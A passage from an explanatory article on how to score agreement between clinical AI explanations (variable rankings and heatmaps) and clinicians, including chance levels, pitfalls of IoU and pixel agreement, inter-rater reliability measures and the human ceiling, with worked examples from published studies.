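| 5 each, 3 shared | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 24 each, 17 shared | 0.55 | 0.01 |

Beating random picks is easy, however, because some variables are commonly picked for every patient. Suppose the model and the clinician both always pick oxygen saturation, breathing rate and age, and each choose two more of the remaining 31 variables at random. Their IoU will average about 0.46, although they agree on nothing specific to the patient. Comparing each patient's explanation with the clinician's picks for a different patient reveals this, as it does for correlations.

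### Top *k* or a fixed cut-off

An explanation gives every variable a score, so developers have to decide which variables count as marked. They can take the top *k*, but clinicians often tick as many variables as they like. When the two sets differ in size, the IoU can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. For example, if the model's list has 5 variables and the doctor ticks those 5 plus 5 others, the IoU is only 0.50.

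With a fixed cut-off, such as the 0.5 that Guarrasi and colleagues used, the number of variables above it can vary between patients. In their method, patients whose predictions take a larger shift to flip tend to have more variables above 0.5, which raises the overlap expected by chance. Two patients with the same IoU may therefore show quite different amounts of agreement.

Any cut-off can turn a tiny difference in scores into a difference between "important" and "unimportant". With a top three, swapping the third and fourth variables reduces the IoU from 1 to 0.50. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examined how often such changes occur when the same explanation method is run repeatedly on the same predictions. On a set of credit data, differences in scores almost never exceeded the paper's threshold for disagreement, but differences between the top-three sets exceeded it in 10%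 to 65% of comparisons. Some runs also disagreed about the highest-scoring variable, so swaps at the cut-off do not explain all of the disagreement.

Developers can measure this noise before involving clinicians. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) runs each explanation several times with different random seeds and computes the overlap between runs for the top one, three and five features. If a model's top five features overlap by only 0.60 between runs, an IoU of 0.55 with a clinician is nearly as good as it could be.

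The number of variables also affects the overlap. *Does Lifestyle Information Improve Hypertension Prediction?* (2026) compares the top ten features of different models, once with 19 columns of data and once with 36. Two top tens picked at random would have an IoU of 0.36 with 19 columns but 0.16 with 36, so the two results are not directly comparable. The paper also compares the models on the 19 shared columns alone, which removes this problem.

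### Agreement on rank and direction

IoU does not measure the order of the variables or whether each one raises or lowers the risk. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement between two explanations of one prediction. Twenty-one counted different top features, 19 counted a different direction of effect and 18 counted a different order. All but one thought that the sizes of scores from different methods were not comparable.

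Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures that each divide a count by *k*. To apply them to a doctor and a model, suppose the two list these top five reasons for the predicted risk of a child with pneumonia, with arrows for direction:

| Rank | Doctor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oxygen saturation ↑ | Oxygen saturation ↑ |
| 2 | Breathing rate ↑ | Pulse rate ↑ |
| 3 | Temperature ↑ | Temperature ↓ |
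| 4 | Age ↑ | Breathing rate ↑ |
| 5 | Immunodeficiency ↑ | Heart disease ↑ |

| Measure | What must match | Result | Random lists, 5 of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The variable | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Rank agreement | Variable and position | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Sign agreement | Variable and direction | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Signed rank agreement | All of these | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.01 |

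Feature agreement is the Dice coefficient for two sets of equal size. Its chance level is *k*/*p*, where *k* is the number of top features compared and *p* is the total number of features, and this can be high. In one of Krishna and colleagues' data sets, which had 7 features, they compared the top 5. Random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71, and no two lists could score below 0.60.

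The chance level for rank agreement is 1/*p*, where *p* is the number of features, whatever the length of the list. Krishna and colleagues found lower rank agreement on loan data with 20 features than on the data with 7, and suggest that the number of features may be a reason. Random rankings would score an average of 0.05 with 20 features and 0.14 with 7.

Most studies that apply these measures to clinical models compare explanation methods with one another rather than with clinicians. For example, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that, on heart-disease data, versions of SHAP had the same top ten features as a method designed for decision trees, while LIME ranked the features differently. Such results may be informative about the methods, but a doctor might disagree with all of them.

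*Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) compared explanation methods for two models, using data from two Australian hospitals. One model predicted whether an adult on a ward would trigger a deterioration alert within eight hours, and the other whether a child would be readmitted within 30 days. All the methods gave the same top feature for 84% of the ward patients, the same top two, in either order, for 20%, and the same top three for less than 3%. For readmission, they agreed on the top feature for 55% of patients and on the top two for less than 1%.

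These percentages fall so fast partly because the whole set must match. Two top-three lists that share two features count as disagreeing, even though their feature agreement is 0.67. On a clinician's advice, Brankovic and colleagues left out rank agreement, because vital signs depend on one another and a different order may describe the same deterioration.

A companion study by Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared the models' top features with predictors suggested by experts. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* reports that the top five features for readmission included at least three of the experts' predictors with SHAP and with Deep Taylor Decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs. A logistic regression's top five included one. These counts depend on what qualifies as a match. SHAP's list contained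 the number of previous inpatient stays, which the experts had named. It also contained "length of stay" and "planned the same day", where the experts had named an indicator for a stay longer than one day. SHAP apparently reaches three only if both of these count as matches.

For the ward patients, Brankovic and colleagues could also check the explanations without relying on clinicians' opinions, because the hospital's system recorded which vital sign triggered each alert. They compared the top feature with this trigger, using only alerts that the model had predicted correctly. SHAP's top feature matched for 48% of patients with a gradient-boosted tree model and 69% with a neural network. When they excluded patients whose top feature was administrative, such as length of stay, the match rates rose to between 75% and 80%. The explanations were no better, because the exclusion only removed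 cases that could not match. For the tree model, it removed 37% of patients, and the original 48% is 76% of the remaining 63%.

### Heatmaps and outlined lesions

Suppose a lesion fills 3% of an X-ray and a heatmap highlights 9% of the image, including the whole lesion. The intersection is 3% and the union 9%, so the IoU is 0.33. A heatmap that highlights only a third of the lesion and nothing else also has an IoU of 0.33. These errors differ clinically, because the first heatmap covers the lesion but is too broad, while the second misses most of the lesion.

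Two other measures are the hit rate and the mass inside the region. The hit rate uses only the highest-scoring pixel in each heatmap. It is the share of cases in which that pixel falls inside the reference region, so a single image is either a hit or a miss. The mass inside the region uses every pixel's score, dividing the sum inside the region by the sum over the whole image. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) introduced this measure as relevance mass accuracy, so that developers would not need a cut-off.

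In the basic heatmap below, the lesion's pixels score 1, the surrounding 6% of the image scores 0.5, and the rest scores 0. The IoU calculation rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, then applies a cut-off of 0.5.

| Heatmap | IoU | Peak inside? | Mass inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.33 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Basic, plus a faint 0.05 over another 90% of the image | 0.33 | Yes | 0.29 |
| Basic, plus one stray pixel scoring 1.5 outside the lesion | Almost 1 | No | 0.50 |
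| A third of the lesion scores 1, the rest of the image 0 | 0.33 | Yes | 1 |

The faint background, which a clinician might not notice, nearly halves the mass inside. The stray pixel turns a hit into a miss. It also raises the IoU, because rescaling reduces the lesion's scores to 0.67 and the surrounding area's to 0.33, which puts only the surrounding area below the cut-off. If the stray pixel scored 2.5, the lesion would fall below the cut-off too and the IoU would be 0.

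Changing the cut-off has an equally large effect. For the heatmap with the faint background, the IoU is 1 at a cut-off of 0.6, 0.33 at 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.05. Researchers choose the cut-off in different ways. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* uses Otsu's method, which finds the value that best separates an image's bright pixels from its dark ones. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) chose a separate cut-off for each finding by maximising the IoU with radiologists' outlines on a validation set, then tested on other images. Cut-offs tuned this way will usually give higher IoUs than an arbitrary 0.5.

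*LEMON* (2026) avoids relying on a single cut-off by computing the IoU at a series of cut-offs and reporting the area under the resulting curve. It also reports pixel-level average precision, which is high if pixels inside the reference region tend to score higher than those outside it.

No measure of overlap can show whether a mismatch is an error. Wienholt and colleagues point out that doctors naturally outline the whole of an enlarged heart, while heatmaps tend to highlight only the edges that distinguish it from a normal one. The edges are a sensible place to look for enlargement, but a heatmap that highlights only them has a low IoU with an outline of the whole heart.

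### The size of the lesion

For images, the overlap expected by chance depends on area. If a lesion fills 3% of the image, a randomly placed peak falls inside it about 3% of the time, and a heatmap with equal scores everywhere has 3% of its mass inside it. If 9% of the pixels are highlighted at random, Chung and colleagues' formula gives an expected IoU with the lesion of 0.02.

Large findings are therefore easier to hit. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, one model's hit rate was 0.96 for enlarged hearts in images from one hospital and 0.05 for thickening of the lung's lining in images from another. An enlarged heart fills much of the chest, while thickened lining is usually a narrow band along its edge, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses the right evidence for one finding and the wrong evidence for the other.

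Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, measured heatmaps from 11 models on findings of very different sizes. They used rank accuracy, which is also from the CLEVR-XAI paper. If the reference region contains K pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that fall inside it. This is feature agreement applied to pixels, and its chance level is the fraction of the image that the region covers.

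| Finding | Average share of image | Lowest rank accuracy | Highest rank accuracy | Highest divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 infection | 18.1% | 0.195 | 0.377 | 2.1 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.4% | 0.009 | 0.033 | 2.4 |

The best heatmaps for the two findings beat chance by a similar factor, even though the pneumothorax scores are much lower than the others. Cedro and Chlebus mention the small regions as one explanation for the low scores, but also suggest that the models may rely on cues outside them. The scores are consistent with this suggestion but give it little support, since a coarse heatmap centred close to a thin pneumothorax could score just as badly.

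Dividing by the chance level makes regions of different sizes easier to compare. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* does this for the heatmap mass inside the chest and calls the result enrichment. A value of 1 means the heatmap is no more concentrated there than if it were spread evenly. The basic heatmap has half its mass inside the lesion, which covers 3% of the image, so its enrichment is 17. The highest possible value is 1 divided by the region's share of the image, which is 33 for this lesion but only 2 for a region that fills half the image.

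Chung and colleagues' significance test is less useful for heatmaps because it treats every position as independent, which suits islands better than pixels. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it would find an IoU of 0.03 significantly higher than the expected 0.02 (p < 0.001), because it would treat the pixels as 50,176 separate observations. Neighbouring pixels in a heatmap have similar scores, so there is far less evidence than that count implies. *LEMON* instead compares the heatmap with shifted copies of itself, which keeps regions of similar scores intact.

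### Why 97% pixel agreement can be worthless

Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026), in *Is our attention misplaced?*, compared models' heatmaps with radiologists' annotations pixel by pixel. They trained two kinds of network to separate healthy from abnormal chest X-rays, and normal from malignant mammograms. They made heatmaps by occlusion for ResNet50, a convolutional network. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, they used attention rollout, which follows the network's internal attention weights from layer to layer. They applied a cut-off of 0.5, counted a pixel as agreeing if it was marked in both the heatmap and the annotation or in neither, and averaged the agreement over the test set.

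| Images | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 88.07% | 94.72% |
| Mammograms | 94.85% | 96.96% |

Zhu and colleagues call these levels of agreement high and conclude that the transformers' attention "is not misplaced". But most of an image is neither diseased nor highlighted, and all of those pixels count as agreement. With a lesion that fills 3% of the image, the measures rank three heatmaps very differently:

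| Heatmap | Pixel agreement | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 97% | 0 |
| The whole lesion and another 6% of the image | 94% | 0.33 |
| 3% of the image, entirely outside the lesion | 94% | 0 |

The blank heatmap gets the best score for pixel agreement. A heatmap that completely misses the lesion gets the same score as one that covers all of it. The same problem affects variables, where two random picks of 5 from 34 would agree on 75% of the variables, mostly because both leave them out.

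Healthy images raise the figure further, because their annotations are empty and a blank heatmap scores 100% on them. The accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that Zhu and colleagues report imply that about two-thirds of the chest X-rays in their test set were healthy. Over the whole test set, blank heatmaps would score higher than the transformer's 94.72% unless the annotations filled more than about 16% of the average abnormal X-ray, and higher than ResNet50's 88.07% unless they filled more than about 36%. About half of the mammograms were malignant, so blank heatmaps would score higher than the transformer on that set unless the annotations filled more than roughly 6% of the average malignant image.

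The transformer's lead over ResNet50 is also hard to interpret because the two networks had different explanation methods. A heatmap that highlights less of the image will usually score higher on this measure, wherever the highlighting falls, so the lead could come from the amount that attention rollout highlights at a cut-off of 0.5. IoUs on the abnormal images and the average highlighted area would have helped to show whether it does.

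Zhu and colleagues suggest adding agreement with experts to the training objective so that models' decisions move closer to experts'. If the objective used pixel agreement, training could reward a model for highlighting almost nothing.

### Boxes instead of outlines

The chest X-rays in that study had boxes, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that boxes include pixels that would not matter to a radiologist. While a box lowers the IoU of a heatmap that fits the lesion exactly, it can raise the scores of one that is too large. If the 3% lesion is round, its box fills 3.8% of the image. Suppose that the basic heatmap from earlier covers the whole box:

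| Heatmap and measure | Scored against outline | Scored against box |
|---|---|---|
| Basic heatmap: IoU | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Basic heatmap: mass inside | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Random peak: chance of a hit | 3% | 3.8% |
| Blank: pixel agreement | 97% | 96.2% |

Boxes distort the scores most for thin, slanting findings. If a rib fracture fills a tenth of its box, a heatmap that traces the fracture perfectly has an IoU of 0.10, while a blob that fills the box has an IoU of 1. Boxes therefore favour coarse methods such as Grad-CAM. A peak in the corner of the box also counts as a hit, even if it lies on normal tissue.

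Some findings have several boxes, for instance when there is fluid on both sides of the chest. If developers treat the boxes as one region, a heatmap that covers just one of two equal boxes has an IoU of 0.50, but it still scores a full hit and its mass inside is 1. Those two measures would therefore not reveal the missed side.

### What to do with empty masks

For an image without the finding, the measures give these results:

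| Measure | Blank heatmap | Heatmap that highlights 9% |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | Undefined | 0 |
| Hit rate | No region to hit | No region to hit |
| Mass inside | Undefined | 0 |
| Pixel agreement | 100% | 91% |

Wienholt and colleagues' results show that including such images can change which method scores best. Their model, MedicalPatchNet, splits a chest X-ray into 64 patches, classifies each one separately and averages the results. The patches' outputs form the heatmap. They used these outputs both raw and scaled, meaning multiplied by the predicted probability of the finding. For comparison, they applied three existing methods to a conventional network.

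| Heatmap | IoU where both regions exist | IoU including false alarms and misses | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalPatchNet, scaled | 0.168 | **0.069** | 0.471 |
| MedicalPatchNet, raw | 0.164 | 0.056 | **0.485** |
| Grad-CAM | 0.227 | 0.052 | 0.376 |
| Grad-CAM++ | **0.238** | 0.054 | 0.325 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.215 | 0.049 | 0.303 |

A different method scores highest in each column. Wienholt and colleagues consider the middle column particularly relevant to clinical use because it includes heatmaps that highlight something in a patient without the finding. But every false alarm or miss adds a zero to the average, whatever the size of the highlighted area. If the averages pooled all images equally, the fall from 0.238 to 0.054 would mean that about three-quarters of the images counted for Grad-CAM++ contributed zeros, compared with about three-fifths for the scaled patches. The middle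 column therefore mixes how often a method highlights the wrong images with how well it covers a lesion in the right ones. Reporting a false-alarm rate and a separate IoU for images with the finding would show developers which of the two they need to improve.

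## How disagreement among clinicians limits what a score can show

Developers can also use every agreement score described so far to compare two clinicians. If two radiologists' ratings of the same patients correlate at only 0.50, developers can hardly expect a model's scores to correlate at 0.95 with either radiologist's ratings. To judge whether a model's agreement with clinicians is high or low, they need to know the inter-rater agreement, or how closely clinicians match one another on the same cases.

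### Measures of inter-rater agreement

The simplest approach is to compute the same correlation or IoU for every pair of clinicians, as Guarrasi and colleagues did. The model's agreement with clinicians can then be compared directly with the clinicians' agreement with each other. Other measures summarise agreement across a whole panel in one number or subtract the agreement expected by chance.

For ratings, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between patients. Suppose four doctors rate the importance of the X-ray for many patients. Differences between patients account for 0.5 of the variance, differences in how generously the doctors rate for 0.2, and everything else for 0.3. For a single doctor's ratings,

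ICC = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.50

Averaging the four doctors' ratings divides the last two parts by four, so for the average rating,

ICC = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05 + 0.075) = 0.80

Papers often label these two versions ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k), and the gap between them can be large. In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), five pathologists and three clinicians rated explanatory texts by several language models. For the model whose texts produced the most agreement among pathologists, the ICC was 0.138 for one pathologist and 0.444 for the mean of five. The clinicians' best results were 0.226 for one and 0.466 for the mean of three. Reporting only the higher figures would hide how little any two raters agreed.

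A third version leaves out differences in generosity and gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.63 for a single doctor in the example. It is the best match for Pearson's *r* because *r* also ignores those differences.

When clinicians tick variables, they may agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each tick oxygen saturation for 50 of 100 patients, and their answers match for 90 patients. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.80. If each doctor ticks it for 90 patients and their answers still match for 90, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and kappa drops to 0.44. Kappa can therefore be low when doctors tick a variable for nearly every patient, even if their answers usually match. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025)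 emphasises raw agreement alongside kappa because its annotators gave most responses the same label.

Plain kappa also treats ratings of 4 and 5 as no closer than ratings of 1 and 5. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI tools for emergency triage, two clinicians gave identical ratings on a six-point scale in 48.7% of cases and were within one point of each other in 88.8%. Counting ratings within one point as agreement also makes chance agreement more likely. Two people who picked 4, 5 or 6 at random would match exactly 33% of the time and be within one point 78% of the time. When rating the accuracy of the diagnosis, the clinicians matched exactly in 25.0% of cases and were within one point in 77.5%. Weighted kappa addresses both problems because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones and still corrects for chance.

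Fleiss's kappa can measure agreement among more than two clinicians. For each item, it uses the share of clinician pairs that agree. If three of four clinicians tick a variable, three of the six pairs agree. Kappa averages these shares over all items and then corrects for chance agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For ratings, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two ratings. If this averages 0.8 for ratings of the same patient and 2.0 for any two ratings in the data, alpha is 1 − 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.60. Alpha allows for missing ratings, so it suits panels in which each clinician sees only some of the patients.

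| Answer format | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Rating on a scale | Intraclass correlation, or weighted kappa for two clinicians |
| Rank | Mean Spearman or Kendall correlation over pairs |
| Ticked variables, two clinicians | Cohen's kappa with raw agreement |
| Ticked variables, several clinicians | Fleiss's kappa with raw agreement |
| Ratings or ticks with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Outline or box | Mean IoU over pairs |
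| Single point | Share of points inside another clinician's outline |

### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is the highest agreement score an explanation can be expected to reach, given how far clinicians differ. For correlations, it follows from a simple model of how clinicians rate. Suppose each rating is the sum of a judgement that all the clinicians share and an error of the individual clinician. The errors are unrelated to one another, to the shared judgement and to the model's scores. The reliability of a rating, *R*, is the part of its variance that comes from the shared judgement:

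*R* = Var(shared) / [Var(shared) + Var(error)]

If all the clinicians are equally reliable, *R* is also the expected correlation between any two of them, because the shared judgement is all they have in common.

The errors do not change the covariance between the model's scores and the ratings. But they increase the variance of the ratings, which is in the bottom half of Pearson's formula, and this multiplies the correlation by √*R*. Random noise in the explanation, such as that from LIME's altered copies, has the same effect. Together they give the attenuation formula:

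observed *r* = true *r* × √(*R* of clinician × *R* of model)

For a perfect explanation, the true *r* and the model's reliability are both 1. If a single clinician's reliability is 0.5, the observed correlation will be about √0.5 = 0.71.

Averaging over several clinicians raises the ceiling. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* clinicians:

*R*ₖ = *kR* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*R*]

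For four clinicians, the reliability of the mean rating is 2 / 2.5 = 0.80, and the ceiling is √0.80 = 0.89. The pathologists' results fit the formula, since a reliability of 0.138 for one rater predicts 0.444 for the mean of five.

The choice of comparison therefore matters a great deal. With a single-clinician reliability of 0.5, the expected correlations are:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
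| One clinician with another | 0.50 |
| One clinician with the mean of seven others | 0.66 |
| Perfect explanation with one clinician | 0.71 |
| Perfect explanation with the mean of four | 0.89 |
| Perfect explanation with the mean of eight | 0.94 |

If clinicians' judgements correlate at 0.50 with each other, a model that also correlates at 0.50 with each clinician does as well as a colleague would, but its true correlation with their shared judgement is only 0.50 / √0.50 = 0.71.

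Dividing by the ceiling can also produce a correlation above 1, which is impossible. If two clinicians' ratings correlate at 0.30, the ceiling is 0.55, and an observed correlation of 0.60 would be corrected to 1.10. This may happen by chance, or because the errors are not independent, for instance if the clinicians saw the explanation before rating. A small sample also makes the ceiling very uncertain. With 20 patients, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.30 between clinicians runs from −0.16 to 0.66, so the ceiling could be anywhere up to 0.81.

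### The ceiling for the four radiologists

The six pairwise correlations among the four radiologists in Guarrasi and colleagues' study average 0.825, so the ceiling for an explanation compared with one radiologist is √0.825 = 0.91. The model's correlations with the four radiologists average 0.795, and dividing by the ceiling gives a corrected correlation of about 0.88. The model therefore comes close to the radiologists' shared judgement of how much each data type mattered, but doesn't fully match it. The model's scores would correlate at about 0.85 with the average of the four radiologists' ratings, if each radiologist's ratings have the same variance.

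The correlations also allow a check on the assumption of a single shared judgement. Four radiologists can split into two pairs in three ways. If a single shared judgement explains all the agreement, multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same product each time:

| Split | Product of the two correlations |
|---|---|
| 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.77 |
| 1 with 3, 2 with 4 | 0.82 × 0.83 = 0.68 |
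| 1 with 4, 2 with 3 | 0.77 × 0.78 = 0.60 |

By a rough calculation, chance would rarely produce differences this large with 96 patients. Radiologists 1 and 2 probably share something that 3 and 4 do not, or the reverse. This has little effect on the ceiling, because the four correlations between the two groups average 0.80, which gives a ceiling of 0.89.

For image regions, all four explanation methods had a slightly higher mean IoU with the radiologists (62.75% for latent shift) than the radiologists had with one another (62.1%). This comparison therefore cannot rank the methods by how closely they resemble a radiologist.

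The radiologists' IoU with each other is a benchmark that a heatmap can exceed, because the attenuation formula does not apply to overlap. Suppose each radiologist outlines the same core of 60 pixels plus 20 pixels that nobody else marks. Any two of them have an IoU of 60 / 100 = 0.60, but a heatmap that covers only the core has an IoU of 60 / 80 = 0.75 with each. A method that exceeds the radiologists' IoU may simply draw a more typical outline.

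### Human benchmarks for heatmaps

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) used separate radiologists for the reference and the human benchmark. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 chest X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers then scored these three and seven heatmap methods against the first two radiologists' outlines.

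Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its IoU was on average 24% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for findings small or complex in shape. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% lower. But its IoU was significantly higher than the radiologists' for collapsed lung tissue and for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces.

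Even the radiologists' highest mean IoU for any finding was only 0.72, for enlarged hearts. Their hit rate was above 0.9 for four findings, including pneumothorax, so they often agreed with the reference on where a finding was but not on its borders. Saporta and colleagues recommend reporting both measures, and note that radiologists in different places learn to recognise findings differently. The three benchmark radiologists were certified in Vietnam, so some of their disagreement with the reference may come from differences in training.

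In *Dermatological Diagnosis Explainability Benchmark for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova (2023) used DermXDB, a collection of 524 photographs of skin disease on which eight dermatologists had marked the features that supported their diagnosis. They scored each dermatologist against the combined markings of the other seven, and Grad-CAM heatmaps from 11 networks against the combined markings of all eight.

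The F1 score, a version of the Dice coefficient for graded maps, was:

| | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, average | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Xception, the best network on F1 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| NASNetMobile | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| ResNet50, one of the three lowest | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

No network's F1 was close to the dermatologists'. In IoU terms, the dermatologists scored 0.49 and Xception scored 0.30. If a validation reported only Xception's F1 of 0.46, readers could not tell whether the task was hard for everyone.

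Sensitivity alone, the share of the marked area that the heatmap covers, makes the networks look better. A heatmap that covers the whole photograph has a sensitivity of 1, so broad heatmaps have an advantage on tiny spots. Jalaboi and colleagues describe NASNetMobile's sensitivity as expert-level, and on blackheads, whiteheads and pustules every network had higher sensitivity than the average dermatologist. A human benchmark is only useful if the measure penalises highlighting too much as well as too little.

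### When clinicians rate the explanations themselves

In some validations, clinicians rate finished explanations. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*, Singh, Balaji and colleagues (2020) asked ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists to rate heatmaps from 13 methods on 60 retinal scans, from 0 (no relevance) to 5 (fully relevant). The network whose predictions the heatmaps explained was 99.3% accurate on its test images, so poor predictions probably caused little of the clinicians' disagreement.

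Most Spearman correlations between raters were around 0.5. The highest was 0.76, and two were slightly negative, both involving an optometrist with relatively little experience of this type of scan. Singh and colleagues conclude that background and training affected the ratings.

If 0.5 is a typical correlation, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the mean of 14 raters a reliability of 0.93, so the panel's average is far more dependable than any one member's opinion. But the correlations combine all the methods and scans, so they may mostly reflect shared opinions of each method overall. The raters could all dislike occlusion's coarse heatmaps, which had the lowest median rating (1.71), and still disagree about which heatmap was best for a particular scan.

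*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how judging methods differs from judging cases. Its method explains a prediction about an intensive-care patient in terms of clinical concepts, such as worsening kidney function. A language model turned the results of this method and of integrated gradients into short texts. Four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared the two texts for each of 50 patients and could declare a tie.

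| Question | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|
| Which text better identifies clinical concepts? | 0.04 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do next? | 0.18 |
| Which conveys its source analysis more faithfully? | −0.06 |

All three values are close to 0, the level expected by chance. The specialists differed widely in how often they declared a tie. On the question about faithfulness, one did so for 45 of the 50 patients and another for none.

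Yeo and colleagues attribute part of the low agreement to these habits, and note that when two specialists both chose a side on the first question, they chose the same one 68% of the time. But all four preferred the new method overall, by margins from 30–20 to 30–3. If each had spread those preferences across the patients at random, two of them would still have agreed about 64% of the time. The panel's answers are evidence that these specialists like the new method's texts better on this question, but they provide almost no evidence about which text is better for a given patient.

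Even the overall preference may come partly from wording. A language-model judge preferred the new method by 33 to 15, but by only 24 to 23 after Yeo and colleagues removed the names and descriptions of the concepts.

### Noise, or several valid ways to reach a diagnosis

The attenuation formula treats all disagreement among clinicians as error. Some disagreement is error, such as when a tired radiologist ticks the wrong box. But one doctor may recognise heart failure from fluid on the X-ray and another from a blood test, and both may be right.

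Repeated cases help to separate consistent differences between clinicians from noise in each clinician's scores. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) quotes a study that included four duplicate cases and measured how much each annotator's scores changed between them. With enough duplicates, developers can compare how closely clinicians agree with their colleagues and with their own earlier answers. Suppose the correlation is 0.50 with colleagues and 0.80 with earlier answers. Then 50% of the total variance is shared, 30% is personal but stable, and 20% is noise. Most of the disagreement comes from consistent differences between clinicians, which better instructions may reduce only if the clinicians understood the question differently.

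Averaging removes noise, but it also removes stable differences. Imagine four doctors who rate without any noise. Two follow approach A and two follow approach B, and the two sets of ratings are uncorrelated:

| Explanation | Correlation with each A doctor | With each B doctor | With the average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows approach A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Mixes A and B equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

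The mixture matches the average perfectly although no doctor reasons that way, while an explanation that exactly matches two of the doctors scores lower. The attenuation formula fails here as well. The six correlations between the doctors average 0.33, so the formula gives a ceiling of 0.58 for agreement with one doctor, but the mixture reaches 0.71 with every doctor.

Developers can look for such groups by showing the correlations between all pairs of clinicians and the model's correlation with each clinician separately. The highest of several noisy correlations tends to be too high, so reporting only the clinician whom the model matches best can overstate agreement, even if matching one valid approach is enough. The fair comparison is between the model's highest correlation with any clinician and each clinician's highest correlation with a colleague.

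### Clinicians can agree and be wrong

Clinicians who trained alike may make the same mistakes, and the attenuation formula counts those mistakes as part of their shared judgement. Suppose 50% of the variance in clinicians' ratings comes from what matters for the patient, 30% from a bias they all share, and 20% from independent errors. Any two clinicians' ratings would correlate at 0.80, so the ceiling would be √0.80 = 0.89. An explanation that captured only what matters for the patient would correlate at √0.5 = 0.71 with each clinician. One that also copied the bias would reach 0.89 and look better than the more truthful explanation, because the clinicians agree on the bias.

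Doctors can give the same evidence the same weight and still draw opposite conclusions from it. Guarrasi and colleagues' radiologists agreed closely on how much each data type mattered, yet their predictions were right for only 69% to 76% of the patients. Radiologists 1 and 2 had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.90, but their published accuracy figures imply that radiologist 1 predicted a severe course for 24 of the 96 patients and radiologist 2 for 46, so they must have disagreed on at least 22.

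Agreement about an explanation can mislead in the same way. Singh and colleagues' panel rated guided backpropagation's heatmaps second best of the 13 methods. The researchers warn that this method acts as an edge detector and does not reveal how the model makes its decision. Its heatmaps may have looked right to the panel because diseased areas in retinal scans have visible edges.

### Reading the two agreements together

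| Clinicians with one another | Model with clinicians | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The explanation is plausible, though it may repeat a bias the clinicians share |
| High | Low | The model, the explanation method or the clinicians' shared view is at fault |
| Low | High | The score may reflect chance, habit or a match with some of the clinicians |
| Low | Low | The comparison cannot show whether the explanation is plausible |

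Developers can learn the most from individual cases where clinicians agree closely but the model does not match them. On one DermXDB photograph of vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches of skin, four networks' heatmaps highlighted the watermark. The cause of a mismatch is not always so visible, and Saporta and colleagues point out that poor overlap alone cannot show whether the model or the heatmap method is at fault.

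If a model scores high even though clinicians agree little with each other, the score is suspect, especially if it exceeds the ceiling. Developers should repeat the comparison with mismatched patients and check whether the model matches every clinician or only some.

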